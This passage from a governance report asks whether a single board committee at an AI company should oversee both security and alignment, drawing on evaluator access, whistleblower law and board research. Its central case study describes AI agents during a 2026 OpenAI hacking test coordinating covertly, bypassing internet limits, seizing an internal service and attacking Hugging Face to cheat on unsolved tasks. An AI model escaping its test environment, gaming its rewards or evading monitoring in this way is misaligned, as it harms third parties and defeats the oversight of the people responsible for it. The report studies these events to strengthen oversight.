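Under the draft standard, the company vets evaluators itself, so managers who disliked an evaluator could find a security reason to refuse or delay her clearance. A right of appeal to the board committee would help. A joint security and safety committee would be well suited to hear appeals, since it would be accountable for a theft if it was too lenient and for a missed danger if it was too strict.

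Evaluators also need to know that they are testing the real system. The draft would require AI chips to produce a cryptographic proof of their identity and configuration, so that people sending sensitive data can check where it is going. Evaluators could use the same kind of proof to confirm that a machine was running the agreed software. The proof would not show that the model they were testing was the one customers or employees use, so they would also need access to the company's records.

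Even evaluators with good access may not get answers. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, could not determine why many of the agents involved no longer existed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They thought OpenAI had probably shut down the tests without realizing what the agents were doing. Besides providing secure rooms, the company therefore has to keep records good enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened.

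### Redaction and non-disclosure

An evaluator who learns something important inside the company may not be free to repeat it. RAND's level 3 includes a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment, and at level 4 the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work. Companies also cut material from the reports they publish. Anthropic lists legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as its main grounds for doing so. All four are legitimate, but "trade secrets" is broad enough to cover most of what an outside researcher would want to know about how a company trained a model.

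When security measures keep evidence unpublished, the public, legislators and outside scientists can't check the company's reasoning. The board committee also loses the help of outside critics, who examine published evidence for free and may notice a mistake that the company's staff and a few part-time directors have missed.

Anthropic has adopted two remedies. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason for it. It has also promised outside reviews of some risk reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it for their success, and the Trust must approve them. They see almost everything, though Anthropic may withhold material to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. It may not withhold material simply because it is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers then publish an assessment of the report, including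 whether the redactions were reasonable and whether the missing material is relevant to any disagreement they have with the company.

Outside review is a good answer to secrecy, because readers who can't see the evidence at least learn what a qualified outsider thought of it. Its main weakness is that the policy requires it only when a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model. This means that the model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Below it, the company could publish a report with most of the important evidence redacted and without an outside review, unless the Trust asked for one.

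Reviewers also comment only after the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have approved the report. They receive it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report and may later require this. A committee could insist on it now for the most important reports.

Reviewers remain bound by confidentiality, so they can tell the public that an argument is weak but can't always show why. They may publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review, so a reviewer who met with obstruction could at least report it. But the reviewers assess a document, and the policy doesn't promise them access to the models, so their review would not replace evaluators working inside the secure environment.

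California's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on advanced AI, makes a similar compromise between secrecy and disclosure. It exempts reports of serious incidents from the state's public-records law, along with companies' assessments of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. From 2027, a state agency must publish an annual summary of the incident reports without names or sensitive details. Outsiders can use the summaries to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not to judge how a company handled a particular incident. The company's board could judge that if its committee asked for the original report.

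### Leak investigations

Security staff who want to catch a leaker look for unusual behavior. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce US government guidance under which lasting disgruntlement and conflicts with coworkers can justify closer monitoring. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add surveillance that combines building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. A company could also circulate slightly different versions of a document to trace a leak. These methods may well catch a spy, but the same signs fit a safety researcher who thinks a release is reckless, argues about it with her managers and asks friends outside the company for advice. If she expects her objections to make her a suspect, she may keep quiet, and the board committee won't hear her warning.

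Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI shows that a leak and a warning can be hard to separate. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. By his account, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's defenses against espionage were too weak, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In remarks published by NDTV, he said that the directors had apparently "hassled leadership about security" and that the company's leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board.

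Silicon UK reported in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, and he denied this. He also said the company had told him the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

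Outsiders can't tell which version is right, and both could be partly true. Sharing the document may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked if he had not embarrassed his managers. Either way, a safety researcher was asking for more security. If his account is accurate, the conflict arose because he wanted to tell the directors about a weakness and his managers didn't want him to. The SSC did not yet exist, but a joint committee would have been the natural place to send the memo. With separate committees, he would have had to take a warning about espionage to directors who did not oversee his field. Similar questions arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

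Good security is compatible with protecting staff who raise concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the security measures at level 2, so that staff can report weaknesses and abuses without fear. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously and gives them more than one person to report to. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, substantiated or not. The policy forbids retaliation and bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

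These promises cover breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak would have less to rely on. If a complaint concerns the officer responsible for the policy, at least one director must receive it, but no matching rule covers complaints about the chief executive. A board committee could close that gap by taking those complaints directly. It should also ask to see any leak investigation of someone who has recently raised a safety concern. A joint committee is more likely to notice such a case, because it would receive both the complaint and the security report. But if it had ordered the crackdown on leaks itself, it might need an outside lawyer to review the case.

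California's SB 53 makes some of this protection a legal duty. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include some thefts of model weights and some losses of control. An AI developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's safety rules. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

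Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes the secure channel and the requirement to post notices of employees' rights.

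The law would probably not have protected Aschenbrenner. A court would have to decide whether, as an alignment researcher, he was responsible for managing the risk of incidents. A general warning about weak defenses might not count as a specific danger. The board would arguably qualify as a superior, but the three outside researchers would not be protected recipients, so OpenAI could still have given the same reason for dismissing him. However, if he had first shown that a protected report contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have had to prove that reason to a high standard.

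The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need the government's help to vet staff well enough for level 5, possibly through classified contracts. A company that signed such a contract could become much harder to spy on, but its safety staff could lose some of their legal protection for speaking up unless the contract preserved it.

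## What did the 2026 incidents and dismissals at OpenAI show about a joint committee?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. About ten weeks later it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation. The break-in supports having one body that sees both security and alignment, although the SSC was already responsible for both and staff still failed to act on the early warnings. The dismissals brought information security into conflict with outside scrutiny, and the researchers took their complaint to a committee responsible for both.

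### The warnings before the break-in

While taking ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, the agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, looking for a way to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

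Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another on May 12, during training, and got around the limits on internet access on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. A security tool then raised an alert on June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The staff who responded traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw agents exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

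On July 4, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. Staff closed the routes they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

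The July 5 repair addressed only security, although the problem was partly about alignment. Staff closed a hole, but the agents still had a reason to look for another. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had then reinforced it. An alignment researcher would probably have asked why the agents kept trying. However, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although a team had seen some of them in May.

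Alignment work could also have helped the security staff more directly. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models during training, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI concluded that misaligned behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is therefore adding a procedure for this behavior to its incident plan, which will specify which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

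The incidents and dismissals are good evidence that security and alignment staff need to work from the same facts. They are weaker evidence for having a joint board committee, because OpenAI had one throughout and it did not prevent the split among staff.

### What the SSC did

In its July 21 disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that strict new infrastructure controls were slowing research and that it was regularly briefing the SSC on the controls and their impact. Three days later, a spokesperson said the company was conducting its entire review with the committee's oversight, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28, OpenAI said it would also go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

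The committee seems to have heard about the incident within about two days of the July 19 alert, which is reasonably quick. But the only briefings OpenAI described in any detail were about security controls. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI said that its safety governance bodies had reviewed the remedies, and described the SSC's role in one general sentence. The shorter summary it published the same day doesn't mention the committee.

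At least on paper, security did not crowd out alignment in the company's overall response. Besides tightening security, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI says this came at significant cost. But it doesn't say who proposed the pause, so the SSC may have insisted on it or only heard about it afterwards.

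The period before July 19 is more worrying, because directors can't connect two warnings if they receive neither. The leaders in charge of the July 5 response did not appreciate what a team had seen in May, so part-time directors probably did not either. The new procedure, as OpenAI describes it, covers when staff should escalate a problem to other teams but not when anyone must tell the SSC. A simple rule would help, such as telling the committee within a day whenever an agent deliberately crosses a security boundary, whichever team discovers it.

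The SSC's strongest power, halting a release, was also of little use here because the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The harm came from testing it. A committee that concentrates on release decisions could therefore miss the period when a model has the fewest safeguards. The SSC can also require changes to safety procedures, but it would have had to know that the tests were going wrong.

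### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice so it could answer their questions and give them more complete data. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

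OpenAI set the scope of the researchers' investigation. It set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to July 13. The scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation process and planned remedies.

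OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR could tell readers when a redaction was important, and it said that OpenAI had cut nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. Citing intellectual property, the company limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

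METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming, and the return visits support this. METR stood by its findings, but admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The admission shows the difficulty of relying on evaluators who need the company's goodwill to be invited again.

The report's scope was a bigger limitation than the redactions. The researchers could explain in detail what the agents did, but it was not their job to ask why staff had let the test continue on June 27 or what anyone had told the directors. Their report therefore can't settle whether oversight at OpenAI worked. The SSC could have filled this gap by commissioning a second investigation that covered management's decisions and reported to the committee.

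METR has since called for investigators to be able to search training data, for instance to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An even more thorough investigation would remove parts of the data and observe how the model's behavior changed. Both steps would require access to some of a company's most closely guarded material.

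### Senator Blumenthal's questions

On September 9, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about the incident and the limits on the investigation. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and why it had given them data for only a limited period.

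Two of his questions concerned the SSC. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors. He also asked whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. He set a deadline of September 24.

The accounts OpenAI had already published leave most of this unanswered. They show that briefings were under way by July 21, but not when the briefings began or whether anyone had told the SSC about the warnings in May and June. Neither the July disclosure nor the August summary lists any recommendation by the committee.

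Blumenthal's second question may also have been too narrow. He described the SSC as a body that makes recommendations to the board, but since the restructuring it has been able to give orders. A committee could truthfully report that nobody had rejected its recommendations and still have failed to use its stronger powers. A more revealing question would be whether the SSC had considered halting a release or a test and, if so, why it decided against it.

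OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight days after it published its reports on the July incident. Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had called the model "less monitorable", which means that its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Monitoring that reasoning was one of OpenAI's main remedies for the incident. The SSC may have studied this problem and decided that other safeguards were sufficient, or it may have deferred to management. The release alone doesn't show which, but the committee's reasons would be strong evidence of how closely it follows alignment.

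### Why did OpenAI dismiss the three researchers?

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

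OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On October 9 it called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

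Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. It also says he understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

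Wang's case is different. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The researchers say the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. They say she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's explanation and Korbak's could both be true. He might have told METR something he should have kept confidential while trying to help an investigation that OpenAI had requested. In that case the dispute would be about whether the rules were clear and whether dismissal was a fair punishment. OpenAI's statement that safety concerns were not the reason doesn't resolve either question. Wang's case is mainly about access to private messages, so it is poor evidence of hostility to outside evaluators. By giving one general reason for all three dismissals, OpenAI made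 it harder for outsiders to judge any of them.

California's whistleblower law would probably not help Korbak much, because it does not cover disclosures to outside research groups such as METR. His protection therefore depended mostly on OpenAI's rules about what he could say.

### The letter to the SSC

The researchers published their letter on October 8. They addressed it to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. The Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own safety leaders, so the SSC was better placed to review a management decision.

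The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They did not ask for their jobs back. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that the company might use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR or narrow the access it gives evaluators. This is their own view of their former workplace, and they had an obvious interest in it. Still, the worry about unclear rules is reasonable, because staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably have fewer of them.

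Neither the SSC nor Kolter, its chair, appears to have replied publicly. The committee may have had good reasons, since dismissals involve private information and could lead to a lawsuit. It could still have acknowledged the letter and said who would look into it. Employees would then have known that someone would follow up on a complaint to the committee.

The letter put the SSC in an awkward position because the committee oversees both the protection of sensitive information, which OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling, and safety, which the researchers said their dismissal would harm. If the directors had pressed for tighter control of information after July, they would have been reviewing a result of their own policy. Some directors might also be witnesses, because Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members. The letter also mentions a rumor that someone had shared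 a "board-level memo" and says that OpenAI never raised it with the three researchers.

The SSC could still have handled the complaint fairly. Any director who had dealt with Balesni's project could have stepped aside, and an outside lawyer could have established the facts. The committee's responsibility for both safety and security was also an advantage, because it could have decided what confidentiality required and what evaluators needed, then written one rule for both.

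The best time to write such a rule was July, when OpenAI brought in the investigators. A short protocol could have named the employees who could speak to METR and the subjects they could discuss, and assigned someone to settle doubtful cases quickly. It would have protected secrets better than a later dismissal, and Korbak would have known what he was allowed to discuss. If the letter is right that the company was making up its policies as it went along, the SSC missed an easy chance to prevent the conflict.

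A similar rule would make evaluators' future access more secure. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. This would be a large improvement on six days of access with a scope that management chose. But Korbak was an employee, and he said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building after a single meeting. Evaluators can't be independent if management can remove them as easily. OpenAI could require the SSC's approval before anyone ends or narrows an evaluator's access, except in emergencies, which the committee would review within a few days.

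### California's lawsuit

A group of 15 states also wanted more information about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta, who had helped clear OpenAI's restructuring, opened an investigation.

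On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and says OpenAI broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

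Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By his account, reported in Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't include the severity of each case, which matters because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website is much less alarming than one that broke into another company. Even so, 80 cases would be far too many to treat the Hugging Face attack as a freak accident.

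In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the state, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. As summarized in AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026), OpenAI responded that it is strengthening safeguards and transparency, which doesn't address whether the count of at least 80 events is correct.

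The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says the company claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that its own monitoring alerted it on July 19 and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, although Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16. A court may have to settle this, and the answer affects how far the SSC's directors can trust the company's monitoring.

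The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the SSC, but the defendants include both the commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board the committee is part of. If the case goes forward, the state could seek records of what the directors knew. Records showing how many of the 80 alleged cases reached the SSC would be especially useful. If the committee heard about only a few, it lacked the information it needed, but if it heard about most and let testing continue unchanged, it would have a harder time defending its judgment.

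### Would separate committees have done better?

Separate committees would probably not have prevented the July attack. The team's May observations might have gone to a safety committee and the June 27 alert to a security committee, leaving each with only part of the evidence. A joint committee could have connected the two, but only if it had received both. Two committees that received the same list of incidents could also have done so. The case for reviewing safety and security together is therefore stronger than the case for any particular number of committees.

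The dismissals give more support to a separate safety committee, because it would have had no part in setting or enforcing the confidentiality rules. The researchers and any colleagues considering whether to report a concern might have trusted it more. But if the committee could only ask the security directors to change their rules, it might have offered little practical help. A joint committee with an independent way of handling complaints would probably serve these employees better.

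These are judgments about what might have happened, since no company with separate committees went through the same events. OpenAI's record doesn't allow a clean comparison over time either. Christiano joined the SSC in September, after the break-in and before the news of the dismissals, so the committee that received the researchers' letter had an alignment specialist whom the July committee lacked.

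The SSC's deliberations are also private, so the public record would look much the same whether its members forced a reluctant management to pause training or approved whatever management proposed. The committee's agendas from May to October would help distinguish the two, particularly if they showed whether the directors kept asking about the agents' motives after the security holes were closed.

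## Does giving a committee a second task dilute attention to the first?

Outsiders can't read the SSC's agendas, so they have to judge the risk of dilution from theory and from other organizations. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) concluded in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of the results, rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expect teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

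### The multitask argument

In the main version of the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on her total effort. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each result it can measure, so she spends her time on the task with the larger bonus. If the employer can't measure one task at all, that task earns no bonus, and any bonus for the other task leads her to put all her effort there. An employer that needs both tasks done may therefore do best to pay a flat salary, even if it could measure one of them perfectly. She still does some work for a flat salary because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to work up to a point and will divide that work as the employer asks.

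A more general version allows one task to make the other easier or harder. If the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the best bonus for the first is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much harder extra effort on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how much harder extra effort on the second task becomes as she does more of it. When the tasks compete for her energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than B₁. When work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer can safely reward the measured task more.

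If the employer can also divide the work between two people, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that only one of them should be responsible for each task. One worker should take the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should take the hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. Applied directly to a board, this favors separate committees for security and alignment.

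But directors don't usually earn a bonus for each intrusion they help prevent. Like the salaried worker in the model, a director on a flat fee has no reason to favor either task. The theory predicts dilution only if something else rewards visible progress, such as praise from colleagues or a lower risk of being sued. Directors have such incentives, but nobody has shown that they are stronger for security than for alignment at an AI company.

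Holmstrom and Milgrom also call their analysis of job design "merely a first pass". It assumes that the employer can separate any two tasks, which isn't always true of output and quality, and it leaves out tasks that help each other. Their more general version suggests that a link between the results of two tasks has little effect on how an employer should set rewards. It matters more whether studying one task makes the other easier to study. Supporters of a joint committee point out that a security failure can cause an alignment failure, which is a link between results. A joint committee could also help in the second way, because directors who have just learned how AI agents escaped from a test environment probably need less time to understand why the agents tried to escape.

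### Is security easier to measure than alignment?

The argument that a second task dilutes attention to the first depends on progress in security being easier for a committee to follow than progress in alignment. The company can count intrusions and hire people to try to break into its systems, but it has no equally clear test for alignment.

However, a company can count only the intrusions it detects. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. A quarter with no recorded intrusions could mean that the defenses worked or that a skilled spy got past them. By its own account, OpenAI took about a week to discover its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and a report to the directors during that week would have looked better than the facts justified. Testing the defenses with hired attackers helps less than it seems to, because they may be much weaker than a foreign intelligence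 service. Alignment staff can also count things, such as how often a model cheats on programming tasks.

Security is probably somewhat easier to measure. Once investigators find a break-in, they can often agree on what the intruder did, whereas researchers can have a full record of a model's actions and disagree about why it took them. But the difference is smaller than it first appears, and separate committees could each still focus on what is easiest to measure. A security committee could spend its time reviewing counts of unrepaired flaws and neglect the threat from spies, while an alignment committee could follow test scores and never ask what the tests miss.

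### A worked example

The following invented numbers illustrate how much dilution might reduce the value of a committee's work. A joint committee has 40 hours a year. It spends *s* hours on security and *a* hours on alignment, and perceives the value of its work as √s + 0.5√a. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a subject adds less than the one before. The 0.5 means that the committee notices only half the value of its alignment work, because the results are hard to measure.

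The committee will keep moving hours toward security until the last hour on each subject seems equally useful, which happens at 32 hours on security and 8 on alignment. If both tasks actually matter equally, the value of its work is √32 + √8, or 8.49, while an even split would give 8.94. The bias therefore reduces the value of its work by about 5%, even though alignment gets only a fifth of its time.

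| Arrangement | Useful hours on security | Useful hours on alignment | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee that chooses its own split | 32 | 8 | 8.49 |
| Joint committee with 20 hours reserved for each subject | 20 | 20 | 8.94 |
| Two committees that each lose 1 hour to coordination | 19 | 19 | 8.72 |
| Two committees that each lose 3 hours to coordination | 17 | 17 | 8.25 |

Two committees of 20 hours each therefore do better than the biased joint committee only if keeping each other informed takes each of them less than 2 hours a year. A joint committee with reserved agenda time splits its time evenly between the two tasks without spending those hours.

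These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If security is twice as important, the right division is 32 hours for security and 8 for alignment, and an even split would lower the value from 7.07 to 6.71. An unequal agenda therefore doesn't prove dilution. The square roots may also understate the harm of neglect. If directors need 15 hours a year before they understand alignment, 8 hours could be worth almost nothing.

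The example also fixes the total at 40 hours, but a company that sets up a second committee may appoint more directors. If the total doubled to 80 hours, a joint committee with the same bias would achieve 12.00, and two separate committees would achieve 12.65 before coordination costs. Most of the improvement would come from the extra hours, which the company could also give to a joint committee.

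Finally, the example assumes that work on one subject teaches directors nothing about the other. Suppose each hour a joint committee spends on one subject is also worth a ninth of an hour on the other. The biased committee, taking this into account, would spend 35 hours on security and only 5 on alignment. It would still do as well as two separate committees that had no coordination costs but couldn't learn from each other's work. With these numbers, a small overlap between the subjects is enough to cancel the advantage of separation.

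### What does delegation cost the board?

Coordination costs are hard to observe, but in *Death by Committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin looked for signs that delegating work leaves a board less well informed. They used software to extract data on the meetings and duties of boards and their committees from 1996 to 2010, then measured how much board activity took place in committees made up entirely of outside directors. These committees' share of stated duties rose from about 25% to about 35%, and by 2010 their meetings accounted for 45% of board activity.

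Adams and colleagues gauged how much outside directors knew by looking at their purchases of their own company's stock. Investors may treat such a purchase as a sign that the director knows something good about the company. Where outsider-only committees held a larger share of the meetings, the market reacted less favorably to these purchases, and the purchases performed worse over the medium term. This suggests that the directors were less well informed.

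The study also found worse results for shareholders. When the meetings measure was one standard deviation higher, the market's reaction to the company's acquisitions was 0.72% lower. Delegation rose around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened the rules for boards. Adams and colleagues associated an increase of that size with a 2.49% fall in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. The fall was 0.45% when they measured delegation by stated duties instead of meetings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

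Their explanation depends on the difference between having the right to make a decision and controlling it. An executive who belongs to a committee has a vote and therefore a reason to share information, while one who attends as a guest can influence the result only through what he tells the members, so he may hold something back. When Altman and the five employees left the SSC in 2024, the committee became more independent of managers but also more dependent on what they chose to tell it. This makes direct access to staff and records more valuable.

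Adams and colleagues advise caution about drawing policy conclusions, and companies that delegate more may differ from others in ways that also affect their value. The study also doesn't compare joint with separate committees, so it counts against a separate committee only to the extent that adding one moves more of the board's work into small groups. Shareholder value is also a poor measure of a safety committee's success, since a committee that correctly stopped a profitable but dangerous release could lower the stock price.

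### Where do large companies put cybersecurity and AI?

Many large American companies already combine security with another demanding task by giving cybersecurity to the audit committee, whose core job is to oversee financial reporting. The accounting firm EY found that 81% of the 79 companies it studied disclosed this arrangement in 2024, up from 61% in 2018. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) puts the share at 75% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Morrison (2025), in *Audit Committee Oversight*, reports 64% for the S&P 500, 55% for medium-sized companies and 53% for smaller ones. These lower figures cover only companies that disclosed the committee's responsibility in the statements they send to shareholders before the annual meeting.

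Boards are starting to assign AI to the same committee that oversees cybersecurity. Corporate Compliance Insights (2025) describes an EY analysis of 80 Fortune 100 companies, which found that 40% had assigned AI to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The audit committee was the most common choice, at 21%. So it is fairly ordinary for a company to put security and AI under one committee. At most of these companies, though, overseeing AI probably means checking how employees use other firms' products, and few of their directors have to consider whether a new model might escape its test environment.

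A board that filled a joint committee from the usual pool of directors would find many more with experience in security than in AI. In 2025, 27% of S&P 500 directors disclosed experience in cybersecurity and only 2.7% in AI, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). An AI company can recruit more widely, as OpenAI did with Kolter and Christiano.

In a 2024 Center for Audit Quality survey cited by the consulting firm Protiviti (2025), 66% of respondents said their audit committee had spent too little time on AI governance over the previous year. The Center's *Closing the Transparency Gap* reports that cybersecurity was audit committees' top priority for the next 12 months. Dilution would produce this pattern, but AI governance was a new subject for most boards in 2024, and directors on a committee with no other duties might also have said they had spent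 too little time on it.

Some boards divide oversight of technology among committees by the kind of decision. Risk Management Magazine describes an insurance company whose audit and risk committee oversaw technology risk, while its finance and investment committee handled spending on digital projects and a third committee handled technology acquisitions. The magazine cautions that an audit committee may see AI mainly as a risk and neglect its strategic uses. An AI company is unlikely to neglect commercial strategy, so this is a weaker reason to divide the work there.

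### The Coast Guard and the Department of Homeland Security

Government agencies are a larger example, and there are published figures for how they spent their time. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States merged 22 bureaus into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The largest was the Coast Guard, which protects ports but also enforces fishing rules, checks that ships are safe and works to prevent oil spills. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argued in a 2006 law review article that the merger put older duties like these at risk. Cuéllar's *Running Aground* (2007) developed the argument as it applied to the Coast Guard. This is the same Cuéllar who moved from Anthropic's Trust to its management in 2026.

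The Coast Guard measures its effort by the hours its boats, cutters and aircraft spend on each mission. Cuéllar found that, between the previous reporting period and the year to March 2003, these hours fell by a third for protecting marine life, 43% for marine safety and 64% for environmental protection. Annual spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Across DHS, the share of resources going to missions other than homeland security dropped from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, according to the department's figures.

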